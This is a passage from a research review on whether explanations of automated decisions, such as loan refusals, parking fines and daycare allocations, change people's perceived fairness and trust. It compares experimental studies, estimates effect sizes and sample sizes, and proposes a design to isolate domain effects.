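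Even the best letter only raised the average fairness rating to around 4, the midpoint of the scale. People went from seeing these refusals as clearly unfair to seeing them as neither clearly fair nor clearly unfair. Giving the cause and giving a counterfactual worked about equally well overall, which fits the finding by Binns and colleagues that explanation style matters little to people who see only one style.

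The empty reason comes close to testing whether people respond to the effort of explaining or to the content of the explanation, which the Dutch police experiments did not test. Averaged over human and automated decisions, an empty reason raised fairness ratings by about 0.35 points, and an individual reason raised them by about 1 point. People seem to give some credit for a sentence that tells them nothing, but most of the gain came with real information. The letters with individual reasons were also longer, so length may account for some of the difference.

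The ratings concern fairness, the only outcome the paper analyses. At the end of the study, however, the researchers also asked everyone how willing they were to trust algorithms with important decisions and how far they trusted public administration to meet citizens' needs. The letters were assigned at random, so comparing these answers between the five groups would be a large test of whether reasons affect trust, and it would need no new data.

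### How much the effect of a reason differed between the domains

The next table gives the gain from each letter compared with the bare refusal, averaged over human and automated decisions. Each figure has a margin of error of about 0.16 or 0.17 points.

| Letter | Refugee placement | Daycare | University |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty reason | +0.21 | +0.34 | +0.51 |
| Rule | +0.40 | +0.69 | +0.17 |
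| Rule and counterfactual | +0.80 | +1.06 | +0.90 |
| Rule and cause | +0.63 | +1.46 | +0.96 |

Henning and Langenbach analysed each domain separately and did not test whether the gains differed, but their standard errors allow an estimate. The gain from stating the cause was 0.83 points larger for daycare than for refugee placement, with a margin of error of about 0.23. The true margin is probably smaller, because the same people judged both cases. The gain was also 0.50 points larger for daycare than for university admission, and 0.33 points larger for university admission than for refugee placement. All three differences are larger than their margins of error.

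This interaction is much too large to be due to chance, and it is the kind that matters for comparing loans with fines. However, it may come from the wording of the letters rather than from the domains. If people cared more about reasons in daycare decisions, the counterfactual should have helped much more there too. But its gain for daycare was only 0.26 points above its gain for refugees, just outside the margin of error, and 0.16 points above its gain for university admission.

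A more specific explanation is the content of the letters. In the daycare case, the cause was that no places were free, which is hard to argue with. In the refugee case, the cause was that the rules on reuniting families cover spouses and young children but not sisters, which some readers probably found harsh. The daycare counterfactual told a mother who wanted a centre within walking distance that she should have looked further away. It was the easiest of the three counterfactuals to act on, yet daycare was the only domain where people rated the counterfactual significantly below the cause. The refugee could not act on his counterfactual, which said he would have been allowed to move if his wife had lived in Hamburg instead of his sister, but participants still rated that letter slightly above the one with the cause.

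The rule for university admission helped very little, and in the human version it did worse than the empty reason. Henning and Langenbach suggest that its length may have put people off. Another possibility is that it made the refusal look like a mistake. The rule mentioned a grade limit of 2.10, and the applicant had 1.90, which is better because 1.0 is the top grade in Germany. Only the letters with an individual reason explained that she was refused because she had 8 credits in biological psychology and needed 10.

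The researchers also conclude that individual reasons effectively closed the gap between human and automated decisions for refugees and students, but not for daycare. Their figures support this only weakly. When the letter gave individual reasons, the remaining gaps for refugees and daycare were nearly the same size, at 0.18 points (not significant) and 0.26 points (significant). The gap for students was only 0.06 points, though the true gap could be 0.2 or 0.3.

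### Four allocation tasks where transparency had no clear effect

Esch, Werner and colleagues (2025), in *AI Resource Allocation*, reached an apparently opposite conclusion. They had 929 people in Germany test an AI system that allocated tasks at work, working-time models, garden plots and kindergarten places. Theirs is the only multi-domain study described here that measured trust directly, using two statements about the AI system.

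Participants typed in their preferences and other details, and waited while 40 supposed fellow users did the same. They then saw one of three screens. One was blank. One briefly listed what the system considered, such as the desired task, the person's experience and whether they liked working in a team. The third described the optimisation algorithm, with a diagram of a neural network and a table of everyone's preferences. An official message then told participants whether they had got what they wanted. The outcome was random, and every participant got their wish in two of the four tasks.

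Getting the desired result raised trust by about 0.65 points on a five-point scale. It raised ratings of procedural fairness by 0.83 points and of distributive fairness by 1.44. The screens had no detectable overall effect on any measure.

Esch and colleagues report Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses predict the data. For people's acceptance of the decisions, the factor was 0.003, meaning that the data were over 300 times as likely if the screens had no effect as if they had one. For trust, it was even closer to zero. These figures are less decisive than they sound, because a Bayes factor depends on how large an effect the researchers consider plausible. The default in the software they used treats enormous effects as no less plausible than small ones, so data that show a small effect can still favour the hypothesis of no effect. The paper does not give the size of the overall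 difference between the screens.

The study also tested directly whether the effect of transparency depended on the setting. Of 30 comparisons between settings across five measures, two were significant at the 5% level, and chance alone would produce one or two. This tests the role of the domain better than most studies do, but it can show only that an explanation with little effect overall also had little effect in each setting.

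People who considered a task more "mechanical" than "human" trusted the system slightly more. Average ratings on this scale were similar across the four tasks, between 44 and 50 out of 100, so the result mainly reflects differences between people. Someone who sees allocating kindergarten places as a mechanical job may already be more comfortable with machines. Transparency and the outcome together affected how strongly these views were related to distributive fairness and willingness to use the system, but not how strongly they were related to trust.

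### Why both German results can be right

The study with 929 people was large enough to detect an effect like the one Henning and Langenbach found. If people's average scores typically differ from the mean by about 0.8 points, comparing groups of 310 would usually reveal a difference of 0.2 points. A gain of 1 point on a seven-point scale corresponds to about 0.67 points on a five-point scale. The disagreement is more likely due to the explanations themselves than to the sample size.

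Participants in the allocation study saw a general description of how the system worked before they saw the result, but none learned why they had not got what they wanted. A comparable daycare letter would explain how the authority allocates places without mentioning that the chosen centres were full. Esch and colleagues acknowledge that they explained how the AI made decisions but not why it reached a particular outcome.

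Participants also learned little from the general description. They had just entered their preferred task, experience and working style, so they could guess what the system would consider even without an explanation. Zijlstra's parking study had a similar problem, because everyone had read about the camera car before the letter explained it. By contrast, the general rule in Henning and Langenbach's experiment was new to most readers, and it raised fairness ratings by about 0.4 points.

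The different decisions people received probably matter less. All the German letters were refusals, while half of the results in the allocation study were favourable. Esch and colleagues tested whether people care about explanations only when they lose, and found that their screens made no more difference after an unfavourable result than after a favourable one. Differences in the measures cannot explain much either, since both studies asked about fairness.

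A rough comparison also suggests that a good outcome and a good reason can both matter a lot. Getting the desired result raised ratings of procedural fairness by 21% of the scale's length in the allocation study, and stating the cause of a refusal raised them by 18% in the other study. Ratings of the outcome's fairness rose by 36% and 16% of the scale's length, respectively. The studies differ too much for a precise comparison, but they give no reason to think that explanations are useless because outcomes matter more.

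Adding one sentence to the allocation study would test this account. Half of the people who missed out on a kindergarten place would read that the place went to a family living closer, and the other half would not see this sentence. If specific reasons matter, the sentence should raise perceived fairness even though the screens did not. The comparison would also show whether such a reason raises trust.

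### Transparency in systems for visas and parking permits

Horvath, James and colleagues (2023), in *Citizens' acceptance of artificial intelligence in public services*, studied transparency as one of several system features. In December 2019 they showed 2,143 people in the UK pairs of systems for processing permit applications and asked which they preferred. Everyone compared systems for work visas. Half then compared systems for parking permits based on where people live, which left the council little discretion. The other half compared systems for permits based on need and caring duties, which left it a lot.

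The researchers varied each system's features at random to estimate how much each feature affected people's choices. The table shows how much less often, in percentage points, people chose a system with the worse version of a feature.

| Worse version of the feature | Visas | Parking, little discretion | Parking, much discretion |
|---|---|---|---|
| No details of the algorithm available | 3 | 5 | 3 |
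| No appeal | 9 | 11 | 12 |
| 80% of decisions correct, not 99% | 18 | 15 | 11 |
| Cost of £100, not £10 | 8 | 18 | 18 |

Participants preferred systems that made details of the algorithm available on request, but they cared more about appeals, accuracy and cost. They saw the features side by side in a table, which probably drew more attention to transparency than it would get in real life.

The effect of transparency was similar for visas and parking permits. The difference between the two effects, 3 and 5 points, could be due to chance. Transparency also had a small effect on how participants rated the fairness of each system, and this effect was not significant for parking permits with much discretion. If anything, transparency mattered less where the council had more discretion, whereas in the Chinese replication of Grimmelikhuijsen's study, the effects were larger under high discretion.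 Horvath and colleagues kept the type of decision constant, which makes the role of discretion easier to isolate, although the purpose of the permit changed along with the discretion.

This experiment concerns access to information rather than an explanation of a decision. No participant had been refused anything, and an offer of technical details would not tell a resident why the council had turned them down. The experiment is therefore compatible with both the strong effect of individual reasons and the weak effect of general descriptions in the two German studies.

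### What a meta-analysis of 90 studies adds

Combining many studies could show whether explanations work differently in different domains. Atf and Lewis (2025), in *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?*, pooled 90 studies from 2017 to 2024. The average correlation between explainability and trust was about 0.2, which means that differences in explainability account for about 4% of the differences in trust.

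The results vary widely around the average. Atf and Lewis estimate that 78% of this variation reflects real differences between studies rather than chance. The published figures imply that the true correlation in most settings lies between almost zero and about 0.37. Domain could explain some of this spread, but Atf and Lewis do not break the results down by domain, so their analysis cannot show whether lending differs from public administration.

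They also do not separate experiments, which can show that an explanation changed trust, from surveys, in which people rate both how explainable a system is and how much they trust it. The pooled number therefore mixes the effect of giving an explanation with the correlation between the two ratings. The paper nevertheless concludes that explainability "does indeed bolster trust". It also says it excluded qualitative studies, yet describes 30 of the 90 as using methods such as interviews and observation, so it is unclear what went into the average.

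An older review, *Fairness Perceptions of Algorithmic Decision-Making* (Starke, Baleis and colleagues, 2021), suggests that the effect of an explanation also varies with what it reveals. The review examined 39 studies and found mixed results for explanations and transparency. In one of these studies, explanations in the same setting made an algorithm seem less fair when they helped people see that it had divided something unevenly, and fairer when they showed an even division. The German letters are consistent with this, since "no places are free" and "sisters do not count" differ in what they reveal as well as in their domain.

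### The untested pairing of a lender and a public authority

No experiment up to 2026 appears to have tested whether the same kinds of explanation have different effects when a lender makes the decision and when a public authority does. Binns and colleagues included loans, but all their decision-makers were private. Horvath and colleagues studied only public authorities, as did Henning and Langenbach. The allocation study did not include a lender.

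Such an experiment would be affordable. In the letters study, individual ratings typically differed from the average by about 1.7 points, and the published standard errors imply a correlation of about 0.4 between one person's ratings in different domains. With similar data, researchers would need about 4,000 people, each judging one decision, to have an 80% chance of detecting a 0.3-point difference between an explanation's effect on ratings of a loan decision and its effect on ratings of a fine. If each person judged both, about 1,200 would be enough. Researchers would also need to test several different reasons within each domain, so that the effect of one harsh rule or confusing grade limit would not be mistaken for an effect of the domain.

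## Differences between loans and fines that can look like effects of the domain

Without an experiment that includes both a lender and a public authority, finding out whether explanations work differently for loans and fines requires comparing separate studies. The table lists the main ones. "Higher" means that the explanation, or the fuller explanation, raised the measure.

| Experiment | Decision | Participant's role | Outcome | Explanation | Compared with | Measure | Result |
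|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schoeffer and colleagues | Home loan | Judged a stranger's case | Refused | Facts, ranking, counterfactuals | Bare notice | Perceived trustworthiness | Higher |
| Langer and Valera | Home loan | Imagined their own case | Refused | Short reason or advice | No explanation | Appeal of the bank | Higher |
| Yurrita and colleagues | House or holiday loan | Judged a stranger's case | Refused | Weights and counterfactuals | List of facts | Informational fairness | Higher |
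| Belton and colleagues | Credit card | Imagined their own case | Four refused, one accepted | How the algorithm used the facts | All facts available to it | Correct judgements | Lower |
| Chan | Loan | Acted as loan officer | Participant decided | Optional account of the risk score | Fixed pay against a repayment bonus | Choosing to see it | Lower with the bonus |
| Fahland and colleagues | Delays in fines and loans | Rated texts | None | GPT-4 text from a larger input | GPT-4 text from a smaller input | Fidelity, interpretability | Fines text harder to understand, rest unclear |
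| Aljuneidi and colleagues, 2023 | Fine at a kiosk | Used the kiosk | Imposed or waived | Dialogue | No dialogue | Fairness, satisfaction | Higher |
| Aljuneidi and colleagues, 2024 | Fine by an AI | Rated the fine | Imposed | More detail | Less detail | Fairness | Higher |
| Zijlstra | Parking fine | Imagined their own case | Imposed | Account of the procedure | Letter without it | Perceived trustworthiness, procedural fairness | No clear change in trust, fairness higher |
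| Grimmelikhuijsen | Visa, welfare-fraud suspicion | Read a scenario | Refused or suspected | Reasons | No explanation | Perceived trustworthiness | Higher, not robust across the two |
| Nieuwenhuizen and colleagues | Police advice | Reported an invented fraud | Advised not to file | Reason, procedure or both | No explanation | Trust, following the advice | Higher |
| Henning and Langenbach | Refugee, daycare and university places | Judged a stranger's case | Refused | Rule with cause or counterfactual | Bare refusal | Fairness | Higher |
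| Esch and colleagues | Four allocation tasks | Used a test system | Half favourable | General description | Blank screen | Trust | No detectable change |

Schoeffer et al. and Zijlstra both measured perceived trustworthiness on a five-point scale, with and without an explanation. The fullest loan explanation raised it by 0.50 points, and the parking fine explanation raised it by about 0.1. The gap of 0.4 points has a margin of error of about 0.3, so it is probably not due to chance. However, it does not necessarily mean that explanations raise perceived trustworthiness more for lenders than for councils.

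But the loan participants judged strangers, one of whom had asked a company for $71,000, while Zijlstra's participants imagined that a city had fined them €69.26. At least nine differences like these could produce such a gap. Some are between loans and fines themselves, and others are between the experiments.

### A refused request and an imposed penalty

A refused borrower has as much money as before, while a driver fined €60 loses money and is accused of an offence. The borrower may therefore want an explanation that shows how to succeed next time, while the driver may want proof that the council has the right car.

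None of these researchers varied this difference on its own. It changed along with the authority's discretion in Grimmelikhuijsen's scenarios, and with the stakes in the 2026 kiosk study by Aljuneidi and colleagues.

Biały and colleagues' review of public attitudes similarly separates uses of AI that people associate with care and fairness, such as healthcare and education, from uses that people associate with control, such as policing. A fine belongs with control, and a loan fits neither group well. In *Fair governance with humans and machines*, people rated human decisions as less fair in predictive policing than in the other contexts, but this difference in ratings doesn't show anything about the effect of explanations.

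### The outcome and the sum at stake

Nearly every letter about a fine is bad news, but many loan applications succeed. In the data Schoeffer and colleagues used to train their model, 69% of applications were approved. A researcher who collected real letters would therefore compare mostly good news from banks with bad news from councils.

Schoeffer and colleagues used only refusals because they expected people to want explanations mainly after an unfavourable decision. Langer and Valera, Yurrita and colleagues, and Henning and Langenbach also used only unfavourable outcomes. Esch and colleagues varied the outcome at random and found that it affected trust far more than their explanations did.

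Unfavourable outcomes can differ in how surprising they are. In their review, Starke and colleagues describe a study in which people found an algorithm less fair the further its result was from what they had predicted. A refusal that surprises a borrower may therefore seem less fair than a fine that a driver expected. In another study they review, less educated people rated an outcome as fairer when they benefited from it, but more educated people's ratings were stable. Two samples with different levels of education could therefore react differently to the same bad news, even within one domain.

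The sums in the two trust studies differ by a factor of about a thousand, although someone who is refused a $71,000 loan does not lose $71,000. Yurrita and colleagues found that an explanation worked about equally well for a house loan and a holiday loan, which suggests that stakes matter little, but even a holiday usually costs many times as much as a parking fine.

Stakes could also change which explanation works best. In one experiment that Starke and colleagues review, people gave more weight to accuracy and less to equality when the stakes were high, though a qualitative study suggested the opposite. If the experiment's finding holds, a sentence about the system's error rate might reassure a mortgage applicant more than a fined driver. A researcher who put that sentence in both the loan and the fine letters would then find an interaction between explanation and domain that was caused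 by the stakes.

### Predictions, past conduct and discretion

A council can use a photograph to prove that a car was parked in a particular bay, so its explanation of a fine can include that evidence. A bank refuses a loan based on a prediction about repayment that nobody can check on the day of the decision, so its explanation has to persuade the applicant that certain facts predict repayment well.

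According to one study in the review by Starke and colleagues, people judge the use of a fact mainly by whether it is relevant, reliable and a cause of the outcome. The relevance of a car's location to a parking fine is hardly in doubt, because the location is part of the offence, but people do dispute the relevance of facts used in loan decisions, as many of Schoeffer's participants did with gender and marital status.

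Banks and authorities can each make both findings about past conduct and estimates. A bank makes a finding when it refuses an applicant for lying about their income, while a welfare office makes an estimate when it suspects fraud because a household uses little water. None of the experiments varied only whether the decision was a finding or an estimate. The closest evidence comes from the FCA's credit cases, where most people noticed a false record but many accepted a refusal that ignored a very high income. Both cases were about credit cards, so a contrast between checkable facts and debatable judgements can arise within one domain.

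Discretion is just as hard to assign to one domain. A bank chooses its own cut-off score, so in this respect a loan is closer to the fines that the kiosk could waive than to parking fines. Aljuneidi and colleagues gave the AI discretion in all their studies, so they cannot show what happens without it. Horvath and colleagues varied discretion between two kinds of parking permit, but the permits also differed in purpose. None of the loan experiments varied the lender's discretion.

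### Trust in the institution and ways to avoid it

People have opinions about banks and councils before they read any letter. Random assignment cannot balance these opinions between the domains, because everyone in the loan groups judges a lender and everyone in the fine groups a council. Biały and colleagues note that trust in an institution can substitute for trust in its AI. For example, someone who trusts hospitals may trust a diagnostic program they know nothing about.

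If initial trust is higher in one domain, this can create a false interaction between explanation and domain, because explanations have less room to raise ratings that are already near the top of the scale. Zijlstra measured initial trust in the municipality, before the letter. Schoeffer and colleagues measured AI literacy but not prior trust in lenders.

Opinions of algorithms also vary between areas of the same government. *The Public Algorithms Survey in Allegheny County* (Lin, Schwanke and colleagues, 2023) reports the answers of 1,566 residents of the Pennsylvania county in 2021. Public algorithms were approved of by 71% in transportation, 55% in public health, and 37% in each of criminal justice and social services. A parking fine relates to both transportation and criminal justice, so a study's results could depend on which of the two participants think of when they read the letter.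 The sample also matters, because between 17% and 21% of people in the non-White groups strongly opposed algorithms in criminal justice, compared with 7% of White respondents.

A refused borrower can also try another bank, whereas a fined driver can't ask a different council for a smaller fine but can usually appeal. Yurrita and colleagues varied the right of appeal and found that it did not change the effect of an explanation. None of the experiments varied whether people could go elsewhere.

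That gap matters for any study that counts complaints. Starke and colleagues describe a survey on university admissions in which students who found the algorithm's process or outcomes fair were less likely to protest, but only those who found the process fair were less likely to choose another university. If an explanation makes the process look fairer in both domains, the council may receive fewer appeals, while the bank mainly keeps customers who would otherwise have left without complaining. A researcher who counted only complaints would conclude that the explanation had worked for the council and failed for the bank.

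### Who judges the decision and what they read

Participants in the loan experiments judged decisions about strangers, imagined being refused a loan themselves or acted as loan officers, but no researchers varied the role within a study. The role could affect trust, because someone who imagines paying a fine may feel some of the irritation of really paying it, whereas calling a bank trustworthy after it refuses a stranger has no downside for the participant.

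Henning and Langenbach's data suggest that a personal connection can matter even when everyone judges the same stranger. Parents rated the daycare refusals 0.15 points lower than people without children did, but the two groups did not differ significantly on refugees or university places. Familiarity went with higher ratings; in the refugee case, each extra point of self-rated knowledge on a seven-point scale went with a fairness rating 0.19 points higher. Across the whole scale, that is a difference of about 1.1 points, more than any letter added in that case. This is only a correlation, but most people probably know more about parking fines than about credit scoring, so familiarity could differ between the domains too.

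The last difference is in the explanations themselves. An honest explanation of a loan refusal is usually longer than one of a parking fine, because there is more to explain. Fahland and colleagues tested a different combination of inputs in each domain, so nobody can separate the effect of the inputs from the effect of the domain in their results. Henning and Langenbach used the same types of reason throughout, but some were harsher than others.

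Differences in which type of explanation works best may also seem to come from the domain when they have another cause. Henning and Langenbach cite an experiment on legal driving limits in which people trusted counterfactual explanations more than causal ones. In their own study, the two types were about equally good for perceived fairness. The studies differed in subject, measure and wording. To control for length, it is better to test short and long explanations in both domains than to cut a loan explanation to the length of a parking notice, which could remove the reasons that matter.

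### How many people each comparison needs

The number of people a study needs depends on how much averages vary by chance. If two groups have n people each, the difference between their averages has a standard error of √(2/n) standard deviations. For an 80% chance of a significant result, the true difference must be about 2.8 standard errors. An observed difference is significant at 1.96 standard errors, and the true difference must be another 0.84 larger for 80% of repeated studies to exceed that threshold.

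The study by Fahland and colleagues had groups of 24 and 23. The standard error of the difference between them is √(1/24 + 1/23) = 0.29 standard deviations, so an effect would have to be large, about 2.8 × 0.29 = 0.8 standard deviations, for the study to have an 80% chance of detecting it. If the true effect were 0.3, a study of this size would detect it about one time in six. Any significant result in the right direction would then exaggerate the effect, because the observed difference would have to be nearly 0.6 to be significant.

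To detect an effect of 0.3 reliably, researchers need n = 2 × (2.8/0.3)² ≈ 174 people per group, or about 350 in total. They need more people to detect a difference of 0.3 between the explanation's effects in two domains, because that comparison uses four group averages, each with random error. The standard error becomes √(4/n), so n = 4 × (2.8/0.3)² ≈ 348 per group.

| What researchers want to detect | Groups | People in total |
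|---|---|---|
| An effect of 0.8 in one domain | 2 | About 50 |
| An effect of 0.3 in one domain | 2 | About 350 |
| A difference of 0.3 between the effects in two domains | 4 | About 1,400 |
| Whether that difference itself changes by 0.3 with the outcome | 8 | About 5,600 |

These figures are in standard deviations. On the scale that Henning and Langenbach used, 0.3 standard deviations is about half a point. A difference of 0.3 points is smaller, so detecting it would take about 4,000 people.

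### A design that could isolate the domain

A suitable experiment would have eight groups. Participants would first rate their trust in banks and councils. Each would then imagine receiving one letter about a loan or a fine, with a favourable or unfavourable outcome, and with or without an explanation. A favourable letter would approve the loan or cancel the fine. Every letter would mention the same right of appeal.

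The stakes should match in how much they matter to people, not in euros. In a pilot study, participants could rate how bad various refusals and fines would be, and the researchers could then pair, say, a €60 fine with whatever loan refusal people found equally bad. The explanations should have the same structure and length and cite the same kind of fact:

- **Loan:** "We refused the loan because our records show two missed payments. The limit is one."
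- **Fine:** "We imposed the fine because our records show a stay of 40 minutes. The limit is 30."

A study needs more than one explanation text per domain. Suppose explanations of the same kind vary in their effect by 0.15 standard deviations, because some reasons are clearer or harsher than others. With one text per domain, this variation alone gives the estimated difference between domains a standard error of √2 × 0.15 = 0.21 and a margin of error of about 0.4, however many people take part. With 16 texts per domain, this part of the standard error falls to about 0.05, and roughly 1,850 people would be enough to detect a difference of 0.3.

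The trust questions must also mean the same thing in both domains. The questionnaire in *A Study on Fairness and Trust Perceptions in Automated Decision Making* (2021) includes the statement that the system can be trusted "to carry out the loan application decision faithfully". Replacing "loan application" with "parking fine" might change the meaning, because a faithful decision about a fine could mean a strict one. Another statement, that the system "is not opportunistic", may remind people of a bank's profits or of a council that fines drivers to raise money, depending on the domain. In their 2021 review, Starke and colleagues found no validated scale even for the perceived fairness of algorithms.

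A person's answer to a statement is roughly a + b × trust, where a is how readily people agree regardless of their trust and b is how much their answers change with trust. If b is 1 for loans and 0.6 for fines, an explanation that raises trust by 0.5 in both domains will raise the answers by 0.5 for loans and 0.3 for fines. The researchers would then find a difference of 0.2 between the domains, although the explanation affected trust equally in both. To prevent this, they can estimate b separately for each statement in each domain and leave out the statements for which it differs.

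A difference in *a* between the domains cancels out when researchers subtract the score for the bare notice from the score for the explained one. But *a* must be the same with and without an explanation. Researchers therefore can't use statements that begin "Given the provided explanations", because people who receive a bare notice have no explanations to consider.

For a behavioural measure, participants could pay 20 cents from their bonus to have an unfavourable decision reviewed and receive €1 if it was wrong. On average, this pays off only for people who think the chance of a mistake is above 20%, so the choice has the same meaning for a loan and a fine. Some letters should contain mistakes that participants can find in a file about their own case. Researchers could then see whether an explanation reduces only unnecessary reviews or also justified ones. To measure curiosity, they could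 follow Chan's second experiment and offer the reasons to people who got a bare notice only after they have chosen whether to request a review.

### Whether a matched fine is still a fine

One could object that this design removes the features that distinguish fines from loans. Drivers do not apply for fines, cannot choose a different authority to deal with, and are accused of breaking a rule. If the researchers match everything except the name of the institution, a null result would show only that it doesn't matter whether the institution is called a "bank" or a "council".

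The objection is right about what full matching can show, but how much loans and fines differ in total and why they differ are separate questions. A council that wants to know whether a bank's style of letter would work for its fines needs the total difference, so researchers should compare ordinary loan refusals with ordinary fines and leave their natural differences in place. To learn why the effects differ, they have to change one feature at a time.

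Two further cases would help show whether explanations affect trust differently because of the type of institution or the type of decision. A bank can charge a customer for paying late, which is a penalty from a private company, and a council can turn down a request for a hardship loan, which is a refusal from a public authority. The table gives invented effects of an explanation on trust, in standard deviations.

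| | Refused request | Imposed penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Bank | 0.50 (loan) | 0.25 (late-payment charge) |
| Council | 0.45 (hardship loan) | 0.20 (parking fine) |

The total difference between the bank loan and the parking fine is 0.30, of which 0.25 comes from moving from the loan to the bank's late-payment charge and 0.05 from moving from that charge to the council's fine. Going through the hardship loan gives the same split. In this example, explanations have a smaller effect for fines mainly because fines are penalties, and a bank should expect equally modest results from explaining its own charges. If the two routes gave different splits, the effect of a penalty would depend on who imposed it.

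Even this approach would not work for some features. A council can enforce a fine with powers that a bank lacks, and an invented bank with the same powers would no longer resemble any real lender.
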